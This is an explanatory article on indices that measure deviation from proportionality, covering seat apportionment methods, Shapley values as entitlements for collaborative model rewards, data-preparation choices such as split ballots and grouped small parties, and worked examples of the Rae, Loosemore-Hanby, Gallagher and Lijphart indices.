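# Measuring deviation from proportionality: indices for seats, and for rewards compared with Shapley values

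## What is compared: shares, entitlements and Shapley values

A proportionality deviation index is a formula that measures how far an actual division of something is from a proportional one. It takes two lists of shares, what each participant should receive and what each did receive, and combines the gaps between them into one number, usually zero when the lists match. Political scientists developed most of these formulas to compare parties' seats in a parliament with their votes, and they call them disproportionality indices. The same formulas can compare rewards with contributions, for example when several hospitals produce something together and each receives a reward. A common measure of contribution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory.

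Suppose that in an election party A wins 60 per cent of the votes, B 28 per cent and C 12 per cent, and there are five seats to fill. Gallagher (1991), in *Proportionality, Disproportionality and Electoral Systems*, used these figures to show how electoral systems differ. Each seat is 20 per cent of the total, so A can have exactly its share, but B and C cannot have exactly theirs. Kotanidis (2024), in *Understanding the d'Hondt method*, a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that a party's proportional share of the seats is rarely a whole number.

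A party's *entitlement* is the share it should receive under exact proportionality, which here is its share of the votes. The *allocation* is what the parties get, for example 3-1-1, meaning three seats for A and one each for B and C. A party's *quota* is its entitlement multiplied by the number of seats, which gives 3.0 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.6 for C. (Writers on elections also use "quota" for the number of votes that corresponds to one seat, but below it always means a number of seats.) The *advantage ratio* is a party's share of the allocation divided by its entitlement, so 1 means exact proportionality. Under 3-1-1, C has 20 per cent of the seats and 12 per cent of the votes, so its ratio is 1.67. B's ratio is 20/28, or 0.71.

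### Who gets the fifth seat

An apportionment method is a rule that turns entitlements into whole numbers of seats. All the methods below give three of the five seats here to A and one to B, but they assign the last seat differently.

The simplest method is largest remainders, which Alexander Hamilton proposed in 1792 for the US House of Representatives. It gives each party the whole part of its quota, then gives the leftover seats to the parties with the largest fractions. The quotas here are 3 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.6 for C, so the whole parts fill four of the five seats. C has the largest fraction and takes the last seat, which makes the result 3-1-1.

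D'Hondt belongs to a different family, the divisor methods, which award seats one at a time. Each seat goes to the party with the highest quotient, which is its votes divided by one more than the number of seats it already holds. With 100,000 votes, the quotients start at 60,000 for A, 28,000 for B and 12,000 for C. A takes the first seat and drops to 30,000, which is still the highest, so it takes the second and drops to 20,000. B takes the third with 28,000 and drops to 14,000. A takes the fourth and drops to 15,000, which is enough to win the fifth, so the final allocation is 4-1-0.

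D'Hondt gives the fifth seat to A, even though A already had its exact quota. Whichever party gets this seat ends up with more than its share, and Gallagher explains D'Hondt as the method that keeps the largest advantage ratio (seat share divided by vote share) as low as possible. The largest ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, if A gets the seat, compared with 40/28, or 1.43, if B gets it and 20/12, or 1.67, if C does.

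The method is named after Victor D'Hondt, a Belgian lawyer who devised it in the 1880s, although Thomas Jefferson had proposed the same rule in 1792. Kotanidis lists sixteen EU member states that use the method, or a slight variation of it, for elections to the European Parliament.

Sainte-Laguë is also a divisor method, with the divisors 1, 3, 5, 7 in place of 1, 2, 3, 4. A party's quotient therefore falls faster with each seat it wins, which helps small parties at the expense of large ones. A takes the first seat with 60,000 and drops to 20,000. B takes the second with 28,000 and drops to 9,333. A takes the third and drops to 60,000/5, or 12,000, level with C. Two seats remain, so A and C take one each. The result is 3-1-1, the same as under largest remainders.

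The difference between Sainte-Laguë and D'Hondt is easier to see if we divide every party's votes by one common divisor and round the results, adjusting the divisor until the seats add up to the total. Sainte-Laguë rounds to the nearest whole number, so a divisor of 20,000 gives 3.0, 1.4 and 0.6, which round to 3, 1 and 1 seats. D'Hondt always rounds down, so a divisor of 15,000 gives 4.0, 1.87 and 0.8, which round to 4, 1 and 0 seats.

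Germany has used the pure form of Sainte-Laguë in Bundestag and European elections since 2009 and kept it in the 2023 electoral reform, according to its federal returning officer, the Bundeswahlleiterin. Gallagher's 1991 statement that Europe no longer used the pure form, because governing parties found it too kind to small rivals, is therefore out of date. The Scandinavian countries in his survey used a modified version with a first divisor of 1.4, which makes a party's first seat harder to win. In the example, the modified version gives the last seat to B, for a result of 3-2-0, so each of the three parties has a method that favours it.

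| Party | Entitlement | Quota | Seat share and advantage ratio under 3-1-1 | Under 4-1-0 | Under 3-2-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3.0 | 60% (1.00) | 80% (1.33) | 60% (1.00) |
| B | 28% | 1.4 | 20% (0.71) | 20% (0.71) | 40% (1.43) |
| C | 12% | 0.6 | 20% (1.67) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

Equal proportions, or Huntington-Hill, is a divisor method that uses √(n(n−1)) as the divisor for a party's nth seat. The first divisor is zero, so every party gets one seat before any party gets a second. Congress adopted the method in 1941 to divide House seats among the states, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computing Apportionment* describes it as the current method. The guaranteed first seat suits states but would suit parties less well, since a party could split and collect a seat for each fragment.

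Under largest remainders, unlike the divisor methods, a new party can cause a seat to move between two existing parties even if it wins no seats and their votes stay the same. Gallagher gives an example with two seats and two parties, which have 68 and 22 votes. Their quotas are 1.51 and 0.49, so the larger party takes both seats. If a third party then wins 10 votes from people who had not voted before, the quotas become 1.36, 0.44 and 0.20. The party with 22 votes now has the largest fraction and takes the second seat. This cannot happen under a divisor method, because the contest between two parties for a seat depends only on their own votes and the seats they already hold.

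Kotanidis states the common view that D'Hondt is less proportional than Sainte-Laguë or largest remainders. Gallagher objects that such rankings assume a measure of disproportionality without defending it, and that each method minimises a different index. The table partly supports this objection. The 3-1-1 allocation gives A exactly its proportional share and every party a seat, but it has the highest advantage ratio of the three allocations. The 4-1-0 allocation has the lowest maximum advantage ratio but leaves 12 per cent of the voters without a seat.

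### Shapley values as entitlements

Votes arrive already counted. In a joint project, somebody first has to work out what each member's share should be.

Game theorists describe such a project as a *cooperative game*. The game has a set N of n players, and any group of them is a coalition. A *characteristic function* v gives the amount v(S) that each possible coalition S could produce on its own. Serrano (2007) notes in *Cooperative Games* that this description omits the choices by which a coalition reaches v(S) and assumes that outsiders cannot stop it from doing so. Using a single number for each coalition also assumes something like money, which members can transfer to one another one for one.

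Suppose the players are three hospitals, A, B and C, that can pool their scans to train a program that detects tumours, and v is the quality of the program that each group could train. The values are v(A) = 3, v(B) = 6 and v(C) = 9 alone, v(AB) = 9, v(AC) = 10 and v(BC) = 11 in pairs, and v(ABC) = 12 together.

What did A contribute? Joining an empty room, A adds 3. Joining B and C, who already have 11 between them, A adds only 1. The answer depends on who came first, and the Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every order in which the players could arrive. In 1967 Shapley, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With three players there are six orders:

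| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The Shapley values, written φ, are therefore (2, 4, 6). The general formula does the same averaging without listing the orders:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

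The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player i, including the empty one, for which v is zero, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, because those members can arrive in |S|! ways and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. For A, the four terms are ⅓ · 3 for arriving first, ⅙ · 3 for arriving after B alone, ⅙ · 1 for arriving after C alone and ⅓ · 1 for arriving last, which add up to 2.

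Averaging over orders is one idea among many that sound fair. The case for this one rests on a theorem. Serrano gives the four axioms in their usual form:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N), the value that all the players produce together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
- Additivity: the payoffs in the sum of two games are the sums of the payoffs in each.
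- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms in every game. Lloyd Shapley proved this in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, from three axioms that impose the same conditions. In the version that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* reproduces, the first axiom covers both efficiency and the dummy player.

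Of the theorem's axioms, efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom are hard to dispute as principles of fairness. Serrano regards additivity as the weak one, more a mathematical convenience than a moral principle. Peyton Young partly answered this worry in 1985 by replacing additivity and the dummy axiom with one condition, that a player who makes the same marginal contributions in two games should get the same payoff in both. Still with efficiency and symmetry, the Shapley value is again the only rule that qualifies. This will persuade someone who thinks reward should track marginal contribution, but someone who thinks it should track need or effort has no reason to be persuaded.

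A party's Shapley value can differ greatly from its share of the seats. Serrano considers a parliament of 100 seats where a coalition is worth 1 if it has the 51 seats needed to pass a law and 0 otherwise. If one party has 35 seats and five have 13 each, the large party's value is 1/3 and each small party's is 2/15, close to their shares of the seats. If two parties have 48 seats each and four have one each, the large parties get 0.3 each and the small ones 0.1 each. Each small party then has 1 per cent of the seats but 10 per cent of the value, because the large parties need its vote. An analyst who took seats as the entitlement would therefore measure deviation from a quite different target than one who took Shapley values.

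### Where seats and payoffs differ

Dividing the Shapley values by their total turns them into entitlements of the same kind as vote shares. A is entitled to 1/6, B to 1/3 and C to 1/2. If the hospitals all receive the same program, worth 12 to each, each has a third of the summed payoffs, so the advantage ratios are 2, 1 and 0.67. As with seats, the actual shares can be compared with the entitlements to find the gap. Chen (2020), in *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning*, a dissertation at the National University of Singapore, drew this link explicitly and searched the research on parliamentary seats, which has about 19 indices, for ways to measure the gap.

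The two allocations have different constraints. Seats are indivisible and their number is normally fixed in advance, so some deviation from proportionality is almost always unavoidable. Money can be divided as finely as needed, so if payoffs are out of proportion to Shapley values, either someone chose that or another requirement forced it.

Some rewards can also be copied. Chen considers two data owners whose data are worth 1 each alone and 2 together. The Shapley value is 1 each, and if the reward were money that would be the end of it. But a trained model costs almost nothing to duplicate, so both owners can have the model worth 2. Chen therefore replaces the usual limit, that payoffs sum to no more than v(N), with a limit of v(N) on each player separately, and treats the Shapley values only as a statement of relative contribution. In the three-player game, payoffs of (2, 4, 6) and (4,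 8, 12) are then equally proportional, and the second is better for everyone. (Whether some of the players would still do better by leaving, the question of stability, is a separate condition.)

Copying also explains why anyone would play that game. The three players produce 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 when they work alone, but 12 when they work together. If they had to divide the 12 as money according to their Shapley values, each would get less than it could make alone. With copies, C can move from a model worth 9 to one worth 12, and the others can gain too.

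The number of seats is fixed, so one party's share can rise only if another party loses a seat. The total value of model rewards is not fixed, so a participant's share can fall even when its own reward stays the same. If the payoffs are (4, 8, 12) and A's rises to 8, C still has a model worth 12, but its share of the summed payoffs falls from 50 per cent to 43, and any index based on shares will show a shortfall for C.

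The target list is also less certain for rewards than for seats, because vote totals are recorded but Shapley values depend on v, which is a modelling choice. Chen valued models in two ways, using measures from statistics and from information theory, and found that the choice affected whether rewards could be both proportional and stable.

Finally, payoffs and Shapley values can be negative. Suppose v(A) = 4, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 2, so B lowers the total from 4 to 2 by joining A. A adds 4 when first and 2 when second, an average of 3. B adds 0 when first and −2 when second, an average of −1. These values sum to 2, as efficiency requires, so A's entitlement is 150 per cent and B's is −50 per cent. If B receives nothing, its advantage ratio is zero, the same as party C's under D'Hondt, even though B got more than its entitlement and C got less.

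## Preparing the two sets of shares

Election results do not always show what each party was entitled to. In some countries every voter casts two votes, which can go to different parties. Published results often group the smallest parties as "Others", and under some systems voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Anyone measuring the deviation must decide how to handle these cases before applying a formula, and those decisions can change the result as much as the choice of index.

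Three common indices are enough to show the effect. The Loosemore-Hanby index is half the sum of the absolute differences between each party's seat share and vote share. The Gallagher index is the square root of half the sum of the squared differences. The Sainte-Laguë index is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the party's vote share.

### List votes or constituency votes

Scotland elects its parliament with a mixed-member system. Voters choose a constituency candidate on one ballot and a party list on the other. In each of the 73 constituencies, the candidate with the most votes wins. The 56 list seats then go mainly to parties that won fewer constituencies than their share of the list vote would give them.

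In May 2026 the Scottish National Party (SNP) won 58 of the 129 seats, or 45.0 per cent, on 27.2 per cent of the list vote, according to Aiton, Feeney-Seale and colleagues (2026), in *Election 2026*, a briefing on the result for the Scottish Parliament. It did much better in the constituencies, with 38.2 per cent of the vote. Its advantage ratio is therefore 1.65 on list votes and 1.18 on constituency votes. Sullivan (2026), in *What we learnt from Scotland’s 2026 elections*, gives every party's share on both ballots, and those shares produce the following values (the Gallagher index here leaves out the votes for Others):

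| Index | On list votes | On constituency votes |
|---|---|---|
| Loosemore-Hanby | 17.8 | 16.1 |
| Gallagher | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 19.0 | 44.3 |

Using constituency votes shrinks the SNP's gap from 17.8 points to 6.8, so the first two indices fall. The Sainte-Laguë index more than doubles, to 44 points, of which the Greens account for 38. They stood in only 6 of the 73 constituencies and took 2.3 per cent of the constituency vote, but won 11.6 per cent of the seats, mostly from the lists.

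Most researchers use the list vote. This matches the avowed aim of Scotland's system, which Curtice (2026) describes in *The electoral system* as seats in proportion to list votes. The SNP won 18 more seats than it would have if all the seats in each region had been divided in proportion to list votes. Ballot Box Scotland's *SP26* (2026) also objects to using constituency votes because many parties barely stand in the constituencies and first-past-the-post gives people the strongest reasons to vote tactically.

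Hanretty (2026) argues in *The measurement of disproportionality in mixed member systems* that list votes alone are a bad basis for measuring disproportionality in these systems. In South Korea the lists fill only about 15 per cent of the seats, so nobody designed the system to make seats match list votes. In Albania in 2005 the Democratic Party told its supporters to give their list votes to smaller allied parties. It won 40 per cent of the seats on 7.7 per cent of the list vote, and that gap alone raises the Gallagher index to about 23. But the party had 44 per cent of the constituency vote, and by that measure it was slightly under-represented.

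Vote lending causes a milder version of the same problem. Supporters of Germany's Christian Democrats sometimes give their list vote to the Free Democrats (FDP), a likely coalition partner, to lift it over the 5 per cent threshold. In 2013 the FDP still fell short, so an index based on list votes treats all its list voters as unrepresented, including those who also voted for a Christian Democrat and were well represented that way.

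In Newswav's *Holyrood election 2026 was ‘least proportional’ Scotland has ever had* (2026), the political scientist Ailsa Henderson says that more than half of Scottish voters backed different parties on the constituency and list ballots, up from about 30 per cent in 2021. YouGov's *A breakdown of how Scotland voted in the 2026 Scottish Parliament election* (2026) found that 26 per cent of the SNP's constituency voters chose the Greens on the list.

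Scottish evidence counts against Hanretty's view that the list vote is less sincere than the constituency vote. In *Dinnae waste yer vote* (2026), the Scottish Election Study asked people who split their votes in 2021 why they had done so, and the most common answer, from 33 per cent, was that they had voted tactically in the constituency. So there is a decent case for using both ballots, but not for assuming that the constituency vote shows what people really want.

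### An index for voters with two votes

Hanretty's solution is to measure how well the system treated each type of voter instead of each party. A voter type is the set of parties someone supported on the two ballots, in either order. One type voted SNP twice, another voted once for the SNP and once for the Greens, and so on. For a voter who supported parties i and j, the advantage ratio is

Aₜ = ½ (sᵢ/qᵢ + sⱼ/qⱼ)

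where sᵢ is party i's share of the seats and qᵢ is the share of voters who chose party i on at least one ballot. (If both votes went to the same party, i and j are the same.) People who split their votes count towards two parties, so the q's add up to more than 100 per cent and the average ratio comes out below 1. Hanretty corrects for this by dividing every ratio by the average, Ā. If pₜ is the share of voters who belong to type t, the extended Sainte-Laguë index is

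D* = Σ pₜ (Aₜ/Ā − 1)²

If nobody splits their votes, this is the ordinary Sainte-Laguë index.

In 2021 the SNP won 49.6 per cent of the seats, and 49.9 per cent of voters chose it on at least one ballot, so its ratio was 0.99. The Greens won 6.2 per cent of the seats and 8.8 per cent of voters chose them, so their ratio was 0.71. For the almost 7 per cent of voters who chose both parties, the ratio is the average of these two, 0.85. The average over all voters was 0.83, so this group's corrected ratio is 1.03, close to exact proportionality. On list votes alone, most of the group would count as Green voters, with a ratio of 0.76.

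Hanretty reports an extended index of 5.3 per cent for 2021 and an ordinary index of 6.9 per cent on list votes. His table of voter types gives the same 5.3. But the official list results give an ordinary Sainte-Laguë index of about 8.5 per cent, and 6.9 is the value of the Gallagher index on the same votes when parties without seats are left out. The real difference between the two methods is probably about twice the published one.

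Hanretty also calculated the extended index for mixed-member elections in other countries, and it was typically about two thirds of the ordinary one. The ranking of elections can change too. New Zealand in 2023 and South Korea in 2012 have nearly the same ordinary index (6.4 and 6.6 per cent), but the extended index is much higher for South Korea. Constituencies fill most Korean seats and heavily favour the two big parties, so a voter who gave one vote to a small party usually got very little for it.

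The index's main drawback is that it needs survey data, because official results give the totals on each ballot but not how individual voters combined their votes. For 2021 Hanretty used the Scottish Election Study's survey, reweighted to match the official totals. Albania's 2005 election is the clearest example of misleading list votes, but he had to drop it because the Albanian survey contained no voters for some parties that won seats.

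Without a survey, one could average each party's share on the two ballots and compute the ordinary index from the averages. Across Hanretty's elections, the result correlates with the extended index at 0.88, compared with 0.73 for list votes alone. He rejects this method because it handles decoy lists and lent votes badly. He acknowledges that his own index also has arbitrary elements, since it gives the two ballots equal weight and treats a Christian Democrat who lends a list vote to the FDP exactly like an FDP supporter who does the reverse.

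### Grouping small parties

Suppose party A wins 50 per cent of the votes and 56 per cent of the seats, and party B wins 40 per cent of the votes and 44 per cent of the seats. The other 10 per cent of the votes go to parties that win no seats. If the results list these parties as one block, the block's squared gap is 10², or 100. If the results list them as ten parties with 1 per cent each, their squared gaps add up to 10.

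The absolute gaps add up to 10 either way, and so do the Sainte-Laguë terms, because a seatless party with vote share v contributes (0 − v)²/v = v.

| Index | One block of 10% | Ten parties of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Loosemore-Hanby | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gallagher | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 11.1 | 11.1 |

Grouping parties into a block is safe for the Sainte-Laguë index only if none of them has won a seat. Suppose the same ten parties are grouped with a small party C, which has 2 per cent of the votes and 4 per cent of the seats. Counted separately, C contributes (4 − 2)²/2 = 2 to the index and the ten others contribute 10, for a total of 12. As a block, they have 12 per cent of the votes and 4 per cent of the seats, and contribute only (4 − 12)²/12 = 5.3. The sum of absolute gaps also falls, from 12 to 8, because C's surplus cancels part of the others' shortfall. The sum of squared gaps rises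 from 14 to 64.

Merging parties lowers the Sainte-Laguë index unless they all have the same advantage ratio. Seatless parties all have a ratio of zero, so merging them leaves the index unchanged. Combining them with an elected independent in an "Others" row lowers it. Gallagher complained in 1991 that the index depended too much on how the results reported tiny parties and independents. In his data, the two most proportional elections by this index were Iceland's in 1979 and Ireland's in February 1982. In both, every party or group in the results won at least one seat.

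Trinity College Dublin's *Indices.xls*, the guide to Gallagher's own spreadsheet, gives advice on preparing data for the Gallagher index, which it calls the least squares index. Ideally, every party and every independent candidate gets a separate entry. The guide's firmest rule is never to treat Others as one party, even if the source gives only their total. When Others have less than 1 per cent of the votes, the analyst can leave them out of the sum of squares, but their votes must still count towards the total, or every other party's share will be too high.

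The guide's preferred approach for larger groups is "least components", which splits Others into imaginary parties half the size of the smallest party with its own entry. Burkina Faso's 2020 election is a good test because the official results cover all 126 parties. The smallest 104 together won 11.53 per cent of the votes and no seats. The correct Gallagher index is 8.16. Leaving out the 104 parties gives 8.09, and replacing them with 30 equal parties and a small remainder gives 8.22. Treating them as one party gives 11.48, which is 41 per cent too high. The guide recommends averaging the estimates from leaving the group out and splitting it up, which is almost exactly right in this case.

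This advice does not apply to the other two indices. Leaving out the same 104 parties would lower the Sainte-Laguë index by 11.5 points and the Loosemore-Hanby index by 5.8, while treating them as one block would give the correct value for both.

Ballot Box Scotland and Unlock Democracy's *Scotland's voting system is far better than Westminster's* (2026) both put Scotland's 2026 Gallagher index at 13.7. Ballot Box Scotland counted all the small parties as one. Without them the index is 13.2, so grouping them added at most half a point, much less than the difference between the two ballots.

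A similar question is whether to count an alliance as one unit or count its parties separately. In Greece in 1958, five groupings ran for election, but nine parties won seats because two of the groupings were alliances. Trinity College Dublin's *Election indices*, Gallagher's dataset of results from around the world, uses the five groupings for both votes and seats. For Italy and Mexico, where figures exist for both parties and alliances, it mostly uses the parties and gives the alliance figures in notes. Either choice can be reasonable, but votes and seats must refer to the same units.

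### Zero votes and cut-offs

In Taiwan's 2012 election, the Non-Partisan Solidarity Union won two constituency seats but had no list, so it received no list votes. The Sainte-Laguë formula then divides by zero. A player with a Shapley value of zero causes the same problem if it receives a reward. The Loosemore-Hanby and Gallagher indices still produce a number, but they treat the party as if nobody had voted for it.

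The zero means only that the party did not run on that ballot. According to Trinity College Dublin's notes, deleting the party and its seats would be worse, because it would change every other party's share of the seats. The dataset therefore normally keeps such parties and gives them zero votes. It leaves out Ukraine's 2012 election, because parties and independents with no list votes won 49 of the 225 constituencies and no figures for their constituency votes were available. Hanretty's index avoids the division by zero, since anyone who won a constituency has votes on at least one ballot.

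Very small vote shares can be almost as awkward as zeros. In Italy's 1983 election the Val d'Aosta Union won 0.159 per cent of the seats on 0.076 per cent of the votes, an advantage ratio of about 2.1. This made the election the most disproportional of the 82 Gallagher studied when measured by the highest advantage ratio alone. He therefore tried a version of the index that ignores parties with less than 5 per cent of the votes.

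The cut-off creates a new problem, because a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in one party's vote share can alter the ranking even when voters and parties fare almost exactly the same. Austria was among the most proportional countries on the modified index, but its Freedom Party had won 4.98 per cent of the votes in 1983. Gallagher found that if the party had won 5 per cent, Austria would have dropped to eleventh place.

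A lower cut-off has the same weakness. The Rae index averages the absolute gaps over all parties with more than 0.5 per cent of the votes. In the example with parties A and B, ten seatless parties with 1 per cent each give an average gap of 20/12, or 1.7. If the same votes go to 25 parties with 0.4 per cent each, the index excludes all 25, and the average for A and B alone is 5.

### Ranked ballots

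If voters rank candidates, it is not obvious which vote totals to compare with the seats. For Ireland, where votes can transfer from one candidate to another, Gallagher used first preferences and saw no reason to think this biased the result in either direction. But later preferences also affect who wins, so one might want to count them too.

Boratyn and Stolicki (2026), in *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, argue that no single measure of votes can suit every voting rule. Suppose there are five candidates and two voters. Is it better for a candidate to come first on one ballot and fourth on the other, or second on both? Under the Borda count, which here gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the five places, two second places are better, with 6 points against 5. If only first preferences count, the first and fourth places are better. (The paper contrasts Borda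 with a rule based on each voter's top k candidates, but that rule also favours the two second places, so first preferences make the point better.)

They replace the vote share with the *aggregate party score*, which is the points of a party's candidates divided by the points of all candidates, under the voting rule's own scoring. In their example ten voters fill three seats, and parties A and B have two candidates each. Six voters rank both A candidates above both B candidates, and four do the opposite. A's entitlement is 34/60, or 56.7 per cent, on Borda points and 60 per cent on first preferences. A wins two of the three seats, or 66.7 per cent, so its surplus is 10 percentage points on Borda points and 6.7 on first preferences.

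Borda points give unpopular parties a rather generous entitlement. With two parties of two candidates each, a party that every voter ranks last still gets a sixth of the points. A party can also raise its score by running more candidates. Boratyn and Stolicki avoid this in their simulations by giving every party the same number of candidates. For real elections, first preferences are easier to defend as a starting point, with a Borda score as a check.

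### Checklist

- Do the votes and the seats add up to the official totals? If not, use the sum of the parties' figures, as Trinity College Dublin's dataset does.
- In a mixed-member system, compute the index on both ballots. If the results differ much, look for survey data on how people combined their votes.
- Give every party above 0.5 per cent its own entry, and preferably every party above 0.1 per cent.
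- Find out whether anyone in "Others" won a seat, and give those who did a separate entry.
- For any party with seats but no votes, check whether it ran on that ballot.
- If the index has a cut-off, move it slightly in both directions and see whether the result changes.
- With ranked ballots, state which preferences count and how many points each is worth.

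## Indices that add up differences in share

The most widely used indices start from the gap between a party's share of the seats, sᵢ, and its share of the votes, vᵢ. (This vᵢ is unrelated to the characteristic function v.) A party with 36.4 per cent of the votes and 40.7 per cent of the seats has a gap of 4.3 percentage points. The gaps always sum to zero, because the seat shares and the vote shares each total 100 per cent. Every index in this family therefore removes the signs before adding, by taking absolute values or by squaring.

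Gallagher illustrated the calculations with Luxembourg's election of 1979, in which seven parties shared 59 seats:

| Party | Votes (%) | Seats (%) | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Social People's Party | 36.4 | 40.7 | 4.3 | 18.49 |
| Socialist Workers' Party | 22.5 | 23.7 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Democratic Party | 21.9 | 25.4 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| Social Democratic Party | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.00 |
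| Communist Party | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Enrôlés de Force | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.41 |
| Independent Socialists | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Alternative List | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Others | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 18.0 | 52.90 |

Four indices turn these gaps into one number:

- Rae: (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − vᵢ| = 17.6 / 8 = 2.2
- Loosemore-Hanby: ½ Σ |sᵢ − vᵢ| = 18.0 / 2 = 9.0
- Gallagher, or least squares: √( ½ Σ (sᵢ − vᵢ)² ) = √(52.90 / 2) = 5.14
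- Lijphart: max |sᵢ − vᵢ| = 4.3

Douglas Rae introduced the first in 1967, in *The Political Consequences of Electoral Laws*. It averages over only the parties above the 0.5 per cent cut-off, so Luxembourg's "Others" are left out of both the sum and n. The second comes from Loosemore and Hanby's *The Theoretical Limits of Maximum Distortion* (1971). Gallagher devised the third in July 1989, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Least squares index*, and published it two years later. The last is the largest single gap and is named after the political scientist Arend Lijphart.

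All four are zero under exact proportionality, but their upper limits differ, so a value means little unless the reader knows which index it belongs to. The Loosemore-Hanby and Lijphart indices reach 100 if one party takes every seat without a single vote. The Gallagher index reaches 100 only if one party takes every seat and another gets every vote. If two parties had half the votes each and a third took all the seats, it would be 86.6. Rae's maximum is 200/n, because the gaps add up to at most 200 points. With eight parties, that maximum is 25. Luxembourg's 2.2 on a scale that ends at 25 is therefore about as high as its 9.0 on a scale that ends at 100.

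### Seats that would have to change hands

The Loosemore-Hanby index is the easiest of the four to interpret, because it is the share of seats that would have to move between parties to make the result exactly proportional. In Luxembourg the three largest parties had surpluses of 4.3, 1.2 and 3.5 percentage points, which add up to 9.0, and the deficits of the other parties add up to the same total. The formula halves the sum of absolute gaps because that sum counts both surpluses and deficits, as the blog post *Measuring proportionality* explains. The index is therefore 9.0 per cent, or about 5.3 of the 59 seats, which would have to move from the three largest parties to the rest.

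Loosemore and Hanby had the more theoretical aim of finding the worst distortion that different electoral systems could produce. The basic idea is much older than their work. Kestelman, in *Apportionment and Proportionality*, cites research that traces it to the Italian statistician Corrado Gini in 1914–15.

*Measuring proportionality* also describes the index as the share of "wasted votes". This is accurate when there is only one seat to fill. In Ireland's presidential election of 1997, Mary McAleese won 45.2 per cent of the first preferences, so the index on the first count was 54.8, the percentage of voters who preferred another candidate. The description is less accurate for a parliament. In Luxembourg, parties that won no seats had only 1.3 per cent of the votes, and the other 7.7 points of the index come from parties that won a smaller share of the seats than of the votes.

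This meaning also provides a quick check on published figures, since no group of parties can have a combined surplus larger than the index. Kestelman (1999), in *Quantifying Representativity*, used this check to find a mistake by the commission that reviewed Britain's voting system in 1998. The commission reported an index of 9.8 for Ireland's 1997 general election, but the combined seat share of the two main parties alone exceeded their vote share by 11.6 percentage points. The correct index was 12.9.

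In the five-seat example with votes of 60, 28 and 12 per cent, the 3-1-1 allocation gives A exactly its vote share, while B is 8 percentage points short and C is 8 over. Under 4-1-0, A is 20 points over, B is 8 short and C is 12 short.

| Allocation | Rae | Loosemore-Hanby | Gallagher | Lijphart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1-1 | 5.3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3-2-0 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4-1-0 | 13.3 | 20 | 17.4 | 20 |

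All four indices give the same ranking, with 3-1-1 first and 4-1-0 last. The highest advantage ratio, which is outside this family, gives the reverse ranking.

The 8 points under 3-1-1 are unavoidable, because no other division of five seats has a lower Loosemore-Hanby index (largest remainders always minimises it). Gallagher considered leaving out such points and measuring only the excess over the best attainable result, which would give 3-1-1 a score of 0 and 4-1-0 a score of 12. But in a constituency with one seat, the best attainable result is to give it to the largest party, so Britain's first-past-the-post elections would score zero in every constituency, however disproportional the parliament.

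### Many small gaps or a few large ones

Gallagher used two invented elections to argue for a new index. In the first, one party has 60 per cent of the votes and 64 per cent of the seats, and the other has 40 and 36. In the second, four parties each have 15 per cent of the votes and 16 per cent of the seats, and four others each have 10 and 9. The absolute gaps add up to 8 points in both elections, so the Loosemore-Hanby index is 4 in both. Gallagher thought the first result was clearly less proportional, since each party was off by 4 points instead of 1.

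Rae's index does distinguish the two elections, with values of 4 and 1. But it can also fall just because more parties take part. Suppose six tiny parties join the first election, each with 1 per cent of the votes and 1 per cent of the seats. The large parties now have 57 and 37 per cent of the votes, and 61 and 33 per cent of the seats, so each is still 4 points off. The gaps still add up to 8, but Rae's formula divides that sum by eight parties instead of two, so the index drops from 4 to 1. By this measure, the election is now exactly as proportional as the one in which no party was off by more than a point.

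This happens in real elections too. Spain's four elections between 1979 and 1989 had an average Loosemore-Hanby index of 15.4, nearly twice the average of 8.1 across Gallagher's data. On Rae's index Spain scored 2.2, slightly better than the average of 2.4, because the index averaged the differences over 10 to 13 parties. Israel, with 13 to 15 parties, ranked as the fourth most proportional country on Rae's index but no higher than ninth on the Loosemore-Hanby and Gallagher indices.

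One fix is to divide by the *effective number of parties*, 1/Σvᵢ², where the vote shares vᵢ are written as fractions. This measure gives large parties more weight than small ones. The two-party election has 1.9 effective parties, and adding the six tiny parties raises this only to 2.2. The adjusted index therefore falls from 4.2 to 3.7 instead of to 1. Gallagher, who found this version in Lijphart's work, thought it still compensated too much for the number of parties and was harder to calculate than his own index.

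The Gallagher index squares the gaps, which avoids dividing by n. In the two-party election the squares are 16 and 16, so the index is √(32/2) = 4. In the eight-party election the eight squares are each 1, so the index is √(8/2) = 2. Adding the six tiny parties to the two-party election leaves the index at 4, because their gaps are zero.

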